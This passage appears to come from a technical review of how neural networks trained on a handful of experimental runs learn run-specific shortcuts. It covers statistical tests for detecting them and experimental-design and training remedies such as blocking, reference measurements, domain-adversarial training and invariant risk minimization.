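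They then added four seconds of silence to the start of every test recording, real and fake, so that silence no longer helped to tell them apart. For a network trained in the usual way, an error score combining missed fakes and false alarms rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. For one trained on recordings with silence randomly trimmed, among other alterations, the score fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

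Removing all frequencies below 2,000 hertz raised the cost for both networks. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of genuine evidence in the speech, so a large effect alone does not identify a shortcut. They also compared the networks on recordings that had passed through a mobile-phone codec, which affects real and fake speech alike. The cost rose by 81% for one network and 68% for the other, and they interpret such similar losses as distribution shift. This interpretation requires that at least one model lack the shortcut, because two models that share it could also fail equally.

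An intervention can also measure ordinary fragility rather than shortcut learning. Hosseini and colleagues deliberately misaligned their brain images and found that large misalignments reduced accuracy on new mice. This shows how carefully users must align the images, but does not indicate that the model identified mice by their alignment.

### Pairing signals with another run's targets

Harris recommends a permutation test for recordings that drift. The researcher measures how well each run's signals predict that run's targets and adds up the scores, then repeats this for other pairings, matching each run's signals with another run's targets and refitting the model. If the original pairing scores no better than the others, the signals contain no detectable information about what happened in their own run. Any apparent success then comes from something all runs share, such as a steady rise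 over time.

With *k* runs, there are *k*! ways to pair signals with targets, including the true one. The p-value is the share of pairings that score at least as well as the true pairing, so it is at least 1/*k*!.

| Runs | Pairings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 = 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 = 0.008 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.0000003 |

With three runs, the permutation test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. With four, it reaches the threshold only if the true pairing beats all 23 others. Harris asks for at least five runs. More runs are needed when some have identical targets, because exchanging those targets changes nothing. If two of four runs follow the same schedule, only 12 distinct pairings remain and the smallest possible p-value is 1/12. If every run follows the same schedule, all pairings tie and the test can't detect anything.

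With ten runs, a random sample of pairings is enough. The p-value is then (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of pairings sampled and k is the number of those that do at least as well as the true pairing, so 999 sampled pairings can give a p-value as low as 0.001. Sampling does not help with three runs, because there are only six possible pairings.

The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if signals and targets are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely. This assumption fails in Harris's example of an animal that performs worse in each successive session while recording quality also declines. The true pairing will score best although neither decline caused the other. The same happens when an engineer raises the flow speed from run to run as the room warms.

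The shuffling must also exchange whole runs, because shuffling single time points destroys the drift. The shuffled data then no longer resemble what chance would produce, and unrelated drifting series can look significantly related. Zhu and Xie included time-point shuffling in their simulations of random walks to measure how badly it fails.

Recent neuroscience studies use this method with some practical changes. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* used 1,000 random pairings and cut all sessions to the length of the shortest. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* tested one session at a time by pairing its brain activity with behaviour from 382 other sessions. With ten runs, the smallest p-value this version could give is 1/10.

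Harris fitted a linear regression within each session, which takes almost no time but tests the dataset rather than a particular network. To test a network trained on several runs, the engineer would have to repeat the whole analysis for every pairing. With ten runs, each left out in turn, testing the true pairing and 99 others would take 1,000 trainings. Fitting within each run also ignores constant offsets between runs, so the regression tests for drift but not for whether a network recognizes the run.

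A single run can be enough if the experimenter chose the target sequence at random. The researcher draws new sequences by the same random rule and checks whether the signals predict the real sequence better than the invented ones. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* compared each session's R² with scores from 1,000 invented sequences. An animal's running speed cannot be redrawn this way, so *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes a separate comparison for such continuous measures.

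Redrawing the sequence is harder when it depends on what happened earlier, as when a controller adds sugar to a fermenter once a sensor reading drops. In *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, Harris and Miller (2023) redraw each random choice only from values consistent with the rest of the record, both before and after it. In one simulated task, a light came on once the subject had gone a random length of time without pressing a button. They redrew each delay within the range that would have led to the same presses being rewarded. At the 5% level, the test found a response to the light in 997 of 1,000 simulated subjects who could see it, and in 48 and 45 of 1,000 for two strategies that ignored it. Redrawing based on past events alone gave false positives for some measures.

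The shuffling method determines which hypothesis is tested, as Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*. They reconstructed features of speech from the brain recordings of 121 listeners. One of the highest correlations was for a very narrow band of slow changes in loudness, which is easy to reconstruct but carries almost no information about the speech. They recommend comparing each correlation with those for mismatched stretches of speech and brain activity, because this preserves the smoothness of both signals.

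A low p-value does not rule out a shortcut that follows the target within each run. If a pump heats the liquid whenever the flow rises, the temperature in each run follows that run's own flow, so a model that relies on temperature still scores better with the true pairing than with other pairings.

### Coefficients and attributions

In a linear model, the coefficients show what the model responds to. In the Delft glucose model, for example, an ethanol peak in the coefficients showed that the model was responding to ethanol. A coefficient on a nuisance variable can be legitimate, since a model may need temperature to correct a sensor's temperature error. Inspecting coefficients works best when the researcher knows from physics where the true signal should appear.

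Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to an output. Adnan and colleagues calculated how their digit classifier's output changed with each pixel, and the resulting map highlighted the white patch. But they also cite three studies that found such explanations ineffective. Their patch was an easy case because its position was fixed and they knew what to look for.

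An attribution map can miss a model's reliance on a sensor offset, because an offset shifts every reading in a window and its influence is spread over all of them. Suppose a window has 4,000 readings and raising any one of them by a millivolt changes the estimate by only 0.0025 metres per second. The map would look almost blank, yet an offset of one millivolt would change the estimate by 10 metres per second. Adding up the sensitivities over each channel reveals this effect.

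Another approach is to shuffle one input's values and check whether the network's predictions get worse. In simulations for *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023), such a test wrongly flagged an irrelevant input as important in 5% of cases when the inputs were independent, but in 32% when they were strongly correlated. With few runs, nuisance variables often correlate strongly with the real signal, which makes the method less reliable.

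### Choosing tests for about ten runs

The table shows which form of signature each test can expose.

| Test | Offset that identifies the run | Drift within a run | Nuisance that follows the target in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-mean baseline | Yes, if the target varies within runs | No | No |
| Elapsed-time baseline | No | Yes | Only if the target also follows time |
| Signal before the target is present | Yes | Only if the drift has already begun | Only if the nuisance is already present |
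| Leave one run out | Yes | Only if the runs drift differently | No |
| Leave one condition out | Yes | Only if the drift or schedule differs | Only if the new condition breaks the correlation |
| Retraining on shuffled run targets | Yes, if runs share a true target | No | No |
| Run-identity probe | Presence only | Presence only, if the runs drift differently | No |
| Intervention | Yes, if the engineer alters the right variable | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
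| Pairing with other runs' targets | No | Yes, if the schedules differ | No |
| Coefficients and attributions | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, if the nuisance has its own channel or frequency |

With about ten runs, it makes sense to start with the tests that need no new training and leave new experiments until last:

1. Plot each run's average target against its date, its place in the sequence and every logged nuisance variable, such as temperature. With ten runs, an unrelated variable correlates above 0.63 in size about 5% of the time, so among ten independent variables there is a 40% chance of at least one such correlation. These variables are suspects for the later tests.
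2. Compute the run-mean and elapsed-time baselines and, if the recordings start early enough, the baseline from before the target is present. If none of them comes close to the network's score, a shortcut based on the run or the clock alone cannot explain that score.
3. Leave out each run in turn, which takes ten trainings, and then each condition. Report every error separately and plot the estimates against the target within each held-out run.
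4. If the target varies within runs on different schedules, pair the signals with other runs' targets, using a simple regression and 999 random pairings.
5. If accuracy drops on held-out runs, probe for run identity among runs with the same target and inspect the attributions, to add to the list of suspects.
6. Alter each suspect in the data and measure how far the estimates move. Then repeat one or two runs with the strongest suspect physically changed and the target as before. This step is worth taking even if accuracy did not drop, because a nuisance variable that follows the target in every run passes all the earlier tests.

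## Remedies in experimental design and training

An engineer can prevent many shortcuts before recording any data by arranging the runs so that nuisance variables do not correlate with the target. Training methods are limited to the correlations in the recorded runs, and several of them fail when a poor design leaves nuisance variables correlated with the target.

### Random order and blocks

NIST's handbook condenses the classical advice into one rule, "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." A block is a group of measurements that share one value of a nuisance variable, such as a day or a furnace run. Blocking means measuring every level of the variable of interest within each block. In the furnace example from the first section, the engineers would put four wafers with four different doses into each of three furnace runs, so that no dose is confined to one run. UT Austin's *Randomized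 Complete Block Designs* adds a third case, nuisance variables that experimenters can measure but not control, which they should log and adjust for in the analysis.

Randomizing the order of target values makes drift less likely to look like an effect of the target. Wind-tunnel engineers usually raise the angle of attack step by step because this is the fastest way to collect data. DeLoach (2002), in *Tactical Defenses Against Systematic Variation in Wind Tunnel Testing*, simulated 20 lift measurements, five at each of four angles from 0° to 12°, while a systematic error in the lift coefficient rose steadily from −0.10 to 0.09. With the angles in increasing order, the error averaged −0.08 at 0° and 0.07 at 12°, which made the fitted line too steep by 0.0125 per degree. With the same errors and a random order, the line was too steep by only 0.0022 per degree. DeLoach puts the prediction error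 at 0.018 for the ordered test and 0.004 for the random one. Both figures are too low because they come from a formula for independent errors, and the drift alone moves the ordered line by about 0.056 and the random one by about 0.011. By either measure, random order reduces the error four- to fivefold.

DeLoach also checked how often such drift occurs. In a real test of ten wing configurations at seven Reynolds numbers, the engineers measured lift at randomly ordered angles. On average across seven statistical tests, 17 of the 70 lift curves (24%) had errors correlated in time. The true share is probably higher, because the statistical tests miss mild correlations when a curve has so few points.

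With only a handful of runs, a random order can still correlate strongly with time by chance. If an engineer runs four evenly spaced speeds in random order, one in three possible orders has a correlation with time of at least 0.8 in absolute value. With eight speeds, about one in 20 exceeds 0.7. It is better to check the order before starting and redraw it if the correlation is strong, or to build an order in which steady drift cancels out.

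### Sweeping the target in both directions

If the target can change during a run, the engineer can vary it to separate its effect from everything that stays fixed in that run. A single steady upward sweep is a poor choice because any steady drift then correlates perfectly with the target. If the target instead rises for the first half of the run and falls at the same rate for the second half, its correlation with steady drift is zero.

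Real drift is often fast at first and then levels off. If it approaches its final value exponentially, with a time constant of a third of the run, its correlation with an up-and-down sweep is still 0.33. Even when the overall correlation is zero, a neural network can predict speed from drift if every run follows the same schedule, because the drift indicates the time and the schedule fixes the speed at that time. Varying the starting speed, turning points and rate from run to run prevents this.

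Two-way sweeps also record hysteresis, in which the sensor's reading depends on whether the target is rising or falling. DeLoach avoided it by approaching every angle from below, which gives cleaner measurements. But a network that will be used on both rising and falling speeds needs training examples of both.

### How to spend eight runs

Some rigs can hold only one setting per run. Suppose an engineer can make only eight runs, four a day, and must choose between recording eight flow speeds once each and recording four speeds twice each.

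| | Eight speeds once | Four speeds twice |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds (m/s) | 5, 10, 15, … 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Average R² of a linear fit on three unrelated nuisances | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Pairs of runs at the same speed | 0 | 4 |
| Speeds that can be held out without extrapolation | 6 | 2 |
| Gap left in the training speeds when one of these is held out | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |

Repeating speeds, as in the second row, does not make it harder for nuisance variables to fit the targets by chance, because that depends on the number of runs. But it does let the engineer measure how much differences between runs affect the estimates. The engineer trains the network without either run of a pair, then compares its estimates for the two. The speed is the same in both, so any difference comes from the runs. If the differences for the four pairs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, the run-to-run variance is (1 + 4 + 9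 + 16)/8 = 3.75, a standard deviation of 1.9 m/s. With only four pairs this figure is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.6 m/s if the run effects are normally distributed.

If each of eight speeds is run once, every held-out run also has a new speed, so this comparison is impossible. This design covers more speeds, which makes it the better choice if the relation between signal and speed is strongly curved and earlier tests have shown that run effects are small. Otherwise, running each of four speeds twice is safer for a first campaign. Running six speeds and repeating two of them loses most of the benefit of repetition, because the upper end of the interval rises from 2.9 to 6.3 times the estimate.

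The repeats should differ in everything that will differ in use. The engineer should make them on different days and remount the sensor before each run. Minitab's *What is a block* describes a similar plan for testing a printing press that allows only four set-ups a day, with the day as the block and a random order within each day. For the flow rig, a further refinement is to draw the first day's order at random and reverse it on the second:

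- Day 1: 20, 40, 10, 30 m/s
- Day 2: 30, 10, 40, 20 m/s

Each speed then has the same average position in the sequence, so a steady drift over all eight runs adds the same average error to each speed. The same holds if the rig warms up steadily each day and cools overnight.

### Reference measurements

Wind-tunnel operators regularly record their instruments with the wind off. According to DeLoach, careful ones seldom let more than an hour pass between these zeros. The practice corrects an offset but not a change in sensitivity, which requires a second reference point. If a sensor reads *a* + *gs* at speed *s*, and the engineer records it at standstill (*x*₀) and at a known 20 m/s (*x*₂₀), then for any later reading *x*

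*s* = 20 (*x* − *x*₀) / (*x*₂₀ − *x*₀)

Both the offset *a* and the sensitivity *g* cancel. For example, a sensor that reads 5 mV at standstill and 21 mV at 20 m/s is at 30 m/s when it reads 29 mV. The correction holds only while *a* and *g* stay constant, and DeLoach points out that zero readings don't protect against changes that occur between them. Recording the references again at the end of the run shows how far the sensor has drifted. The same references must be available wherever the model will be used.

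Molecular biologists have tested this idea on a larger scale. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven corrections on measurements of RNA, proteins and small molecules from four members of one family. One person's cells served as the reference sample in every batch, and the other three people were the groups to distinguish. In the balanced design, each of 15 batches contained all three groups, while in the confounded design each batch contained only one, much as each run in a small campaign may contain only one speed.

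Dividing each measurement by the reference sample's value worked in both the balanced and the confounded design, while centring (subtracting each batch's average) worked only in the balanced one. The researchers also trained five kinds of model, including an average of neural networks, to predict a donor's sex and age group. In the confounded design, models trained on centred data did no better than models trained on uncorrected data, and sometimes did worse. In the balanced design, models trained on uncorrected data predicted as well as those trained on corrected data. These were classification tests with easy labels, but the reason centring failed applies equally to a continuous target.

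*Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* reports that using ratios to the reference material instead of absolute values raised the correlation between the amounts of RNA and of the corresponding proteins from 0.39 to 0.8.

### Per-run normalisation

Engineers without reference measurements often use the run itself as the reference. They subtract each channel's average over the run and may also divide by the channel's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes a constant offset, and dividing also removes a constant change in sensitivity.

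Centring each channel within each run works if every run covers the same range of targets. Suppose a channel reads the speed plus an unknown offset, and one run sweeps from 10 to 20 m/s while another sweeps from 20 to 30 m/s. After centring, the channel ranges from −5 to 5 in both runs, so a reading of zero means 15 m/s in the first run and 25 m/s in the second. The model can still follow changes in speed within a run but no longer has any information about the absolute level. If the speed is constant within each run, centring removes it entirely from the channel's average.

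How much useful information a normalisation removes depends on which property of the signal carries the target. A vibration signal averages near zero at any flow speed, so subtracting the run's mean removes almost nothing. But Swift and El-Kady estimated the flow in their pipe from the strength of the vibration, and dividing a constant-speed run by its standard deviation would remove all of that information.

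Normalisation also leaves part of the signature in place, as it did in the gas-sensor and robot recordings. The average over a run is not available until the run ends, so a model that gives estimates in real time must use a running average or the average over a fixed period at the start.

### Augmentation and domain randomisation

The engineer can also vary a nuisance variable artificially during training, rather than remove it, so that it no longer predicts the target. Augmentation alters recorded data, for example by adding a random offset to each window. Domain randomisation usually means drawing the nuisance variables at random in a simulation, though the term also covers random changes to real recordings. Smith and colleagues propose domain randomisation for their wind-tunnel network.

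A linear example shows how strong the variation must be. Let the speed have a variance of 1 across runs. A flow channel reads the speed plus noise with a variance of 0.04, and an offset channel happens to match the speed exactly in every training run. Least squares then puts all the weight on the offset channel. If the engineer adds a random value with variance *τ*² to the offset channel in each window, the best weight on it becomes

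(1/*τ*²) / (1 + 1/0.04 + 1/*τ*²)

| Variance of the added offset | Weight on flow channel | Weight on offset channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Random offsets as large as the natural variation between runs are enough here to make the shortcut nearly useless, but offsets no larger than the noise in the true signal leave half of it intact.

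Randomisation can only remove nuisances that the engineer has thought of and can imitate. Offsets are easy to imitate, but it is harder to reproduce how resonances shift after someone remounts a sensor. The randomised variable must also contain no information about the target. If the target is flow and a pressure sensor's average reading rises with it, random offsets hide that information too.

The clearest figures for regression come from the fermentation studies. Lange and colleagues halved the error of a convolutional network by mixing spectra, and Klaverdijk and colleagues cut the glucose error on a changed process from 30% to 5% by adding measured spectra of single compounds. The second method is more reliable because the added spectra are real measurements, so nobody has to guess how the nuisance affects the signal.

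### Auxiliary measurements as inputs

A logged nuisance variable can also be given to the network as an input. If a sensor overstates speed by 0.5 for every degree above 20 °C, a network that receives the temperature can subtract the error exactly. But each added input that is constant within a run is another nuisance channel the network can use to build a shortcut.

Suppose the three training runs were at 10, 20 and 30 m/s and at 20, 22 and 24 °C. Two rules then fit perfectly:

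- speed = reading − 0.5 × (temperature − 20)
- speed = 10 + 5 × (temperature − 20)

Any weighted average of the two rules also fits the training data. For a new run at 10 m/s and 24 °C, the first rule predicts 10 m/s, the second predicts 30 m/s and an equal mixture predicts 20 m/s. If that run were added to the training data, only the first rule would still fit.

With few runs, measuring the effect of temperature separately is therefore safer. The engineer can hold the flow constant, warm the rig, fit the slope of 0.5 per degree, and subtract the temperature effect from the data before training. The network then never receives temperature as an input. The engineer has to run one more experiment, but does not have to assume that temperature and speed were independent in the main runs.

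### Adversarial removal of run identity

Adversarial training removes a signature without anyone having to name its cause. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns each window into a list of numbers, from which an output layer estimates the target. A second output layer, the run classifier, predicts from the same numbers which run the window came from. Training adjusts the run classifier to reduce its own error. At the same time, it adjusts the feature extractor to minimise

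target error − *λ* × run-classification error

where *λ* sets the importance of hiding the run. If training succeeds, the features contain nothing that the classifier can use. The usual name is domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Windows from a new run can take part in training without target values, because the run classifier does not need them. *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (2024) compared methods in this way, giving DANN unlabelled data from the validation and test sets.

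Giving the features the same distribution in every run can remove information about the target, because the target may itself identify the run. If the distributions are the same, the average estimate is also the same in every run. The average error in each run is then that run's mean target minus a constant, so the mean squared error cannot be lower than the variance of the run means. For equally long runs at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m/s, this variance is 125 m²/s², so the root mean square error is at least 11.2 m/s. A model that always returns 25 m/s also has an error of 11.2 m/s.

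The same limit applies to per-run centring with a linear model, which also makes the average estimate identical in every run, and to any other method that removes everything that identifies a run. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) analyses the trade-off between accuracy and invariance for both classification and regression. A smaller *λ* recovers some accuracy, but when each run has its own constant speed, the training data provide no way to separate differences between runs caused by the flow from those caused by the mounting.

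Experimental design can remove the conflict between hiding a run's identity and predicting its speed. If every run sweeps the same range of speeds, all runs have the same mean speed and the lower limit on the error is zero. If each speed has two runs, the engineer can train the run classifier only to tell apart runs at the same speed. Hiding that difference need not make the speed predictions worse, since speed does not help to tell those runs apart. This second method cannot be used when each of the eight speeds is recorded in only one run.

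### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object to matching features across environments for a similar reason, namely that the true cause and the target may both change from one environment to the next. An environment is a set of data collected under one set of circumstances, such as a run. Their method, IRM, allows the features to differ but requires the relation between features and target to stay the same. With *Φ* for the function that computes the features, *w* for the output layer and *R*ₑ for the average error in environment *e*, the objective is

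minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ *Φ*) over *Φ* and *w*

subject to *w* being the best possible output layer for *Φ* in every environment *e*.

In an example from "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM), a cause *X*₁ has variance *σ*², the target *Y* equals *X*₁ plus noise of the same variance, and *X*₂ equals *Y* plus noise of variance 1. On a flow rig, *X*₂ could be the heat from the pump. A least-squares fit on both inputs gives *X*₁ a weight of 1/(*σ*² + 1) and *X*₂ a weight of *σ*²/(*σ*² + 1). In an environment with *σ*² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and with *σ*² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. No single pair of weights is best in both environments, so this solution violates the IRM constraint. A fit on *X*₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both and satisfies the constraint.

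The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a penalised version, IRMv1, in which *Φ* itself outputs the estimate:

minimise Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(*Φ*) + *λ* (d*R*ₑ(*w* · *Φ*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

For squared error, the derivative is twice the average of (estimate − target) × estimate. It is zero when multiplying all the estimates in that environment by a common factor would not reduce the error.

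The run-mean baseline has zero penalty because its estimate is constant within each run and its errors there average zero. It also satisfies the exact constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for squared error, this constraint compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them. Runs with different averages have no such values in common. In general, if the features reveal the run, IRM with each run as its own environment does not restrict how the network uses them.

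### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a sharper result for classification. Each sample has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and *d*ₑ environmental features, whose average for a given label changes between environments. The input is a linear mixture of both, and each of the *E* environments has unlimited data. If *E* is greater than *d*ₑ, then under mild conditions the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the invariant features. If *E* is at most *d*ₑ and the averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the invariance constraint and has lower training risk than the correct predictor, so IRM selects it over the correct one.

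The proof relies on finding a combination of environmental features that behaves identically in all the training environments. Suppose two environmental features average 1 and 3 for positive samples in one environment and 2 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative samples and equal variances everywhere. Twice the first feature plus the second averages 5 for positive samples in both environments, so this combination looks invariant although neither feature is. In a third environment where both features average 1, the combination averages 3 and is no longer invariant. Each environment adds one equation and each environmental feature adds one unknown, as runs and nuisance channels do in the theory section. Eight runs are therefore too few to rule out such a combination when there are ten environmental features.

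Arjovsky and colleagues proved a related theorem for linear regression. If the input has *d* dimensions and the learned features have rank *r* (*r* independent combinations of the inputs), invariance in training is guaranteed to extend to new environments when there are more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sufficiently different training environments. For 20 channels and a rank of 10, the guarantee requires at least 13 environments. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that with a single environment, the constraint has no effect and IRM is the same as ordinary training.

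Adding training environments may not help nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is tiny because it differs from the correct predictor on very little of the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it relies on environmental features for nearly every sample. They prove that such a predictor exists and scores well, but gradient descent may not find it.

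The penalised version has a further weakness. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studied a target and two inputs that each took the value −1 or 1, with half the squared error as the loss. In the first case, the invariant input disagreed with the target 25% of the time, and the other input disagreed 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments but 90% in the test. In the second case, the invariant input disagreed 10% of the time, and the other input disagreed 20% and 25% of the time in training but 90% in the test.

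| Method | Test loss, first case | Test loss, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.375 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear output layer, which IRMv1 approximates | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear version solves the first case and does worse than ordinary training in the second. Both cases assume unlimited data, and Kamath and colleagues find that sampling error makes IRM even more fragile.

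### Results with few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues were more optimistic about training on few environments, writing that two were often enough to recover the invariant relation in their experiments. In a simulated regression with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs, they used three environments of 1,000 samples each. IRM estimated the true weights more accurately than ordinary training in all eight versions of the problem, usually by orders of magnitude.

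One of those experiments was Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label better than its shape does, but the relation between colour and label reverses in the test. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports an accuracy of 85.5% for IRM and 71.5% for ordinary training, averaged over three levels of label noise. On Waterbirds+, where the background is the shortcut, IRM scored 63.2% and ordinary training 65.5%.

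Colored MNIST is a favourable case because both colours occur with both labels in each training environment. The colour does not identify the environment, so the environments overlap and the constraint can take effect. A run signature does identify its run, because its value is constant within the run and occurs in no other.

On less artificial data, the advantage mostly disappears. *EMGBench* (2024) tested IRM on muscle-sensor recordings and found that it classified movements about as well as ordinary training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects results on two standard image benchmarks. Ordinary training averaged 85.5% on one and 77.5% on the other, compared with 83.5% and 78.5% for IRM and 83.7% and 78.6% for DANN.

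Recent theory helps to explain why these methods are hard to use. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analysed how a model gives up a feature as a penalty grows stronger. In their squared-error model, the weight on a feature is the product of two trained numbers. For one type of penalty, the weight falls to zero at a strength of

(*a*²/*μ* − *μ*) / *γ*

where *a* measures how well the feature predicts the target, *μ* is the ordinary weight penalty and *γ* measures how much the feature varies with the environment. If a true signal and a shortcut both have *a* = 1, with *μ* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.1 for the signal and *γ* = 1 for the shortcut, the model drops the shortcut at 9.9 and the signal at 99. Any strength between the two keeps only the signal.

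In the experiments, IRM's reliance on the shortcut did not always fall as the penalty grew, and DANN's results were unstable and depended on the random starting weights. All the methods that estimate the penalty from data damaged the true signal at lower penalties with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. A run with thousands of overlapping windows may carry less information than 256 independent samples. Wang and colleagues add that a finite number of environments does not determine *γ* uniquely without further assumptions, so the safe range of penalties is unknown in practice.

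Another approach selects whole input variables instead of learning features. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan that allows a neural network to represent the relation between the target and the relevant inputs. The model assumes that, given those inputs, the errors average zero in every environment. The approach suits a table with separate columns for flow and temperature, but is less suited to raw sensor data, where every channel contains the effects of both the flow and the mounting.

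None of these methods can detect a nuisance that the training runs never separated from the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. For example, if a sensor warms up during every run, its warming has the same relation to tool wear each time, and IRM would keep that relation because it is stable.

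Arjovsky and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by holding back one of their three environments, and an engineer with eight runs could similarly hold back one or two. After comparing several methods and strengths on those runs, the engineer needs another run for an unbiased estimate of the error, as the silicon-wafer study showed.
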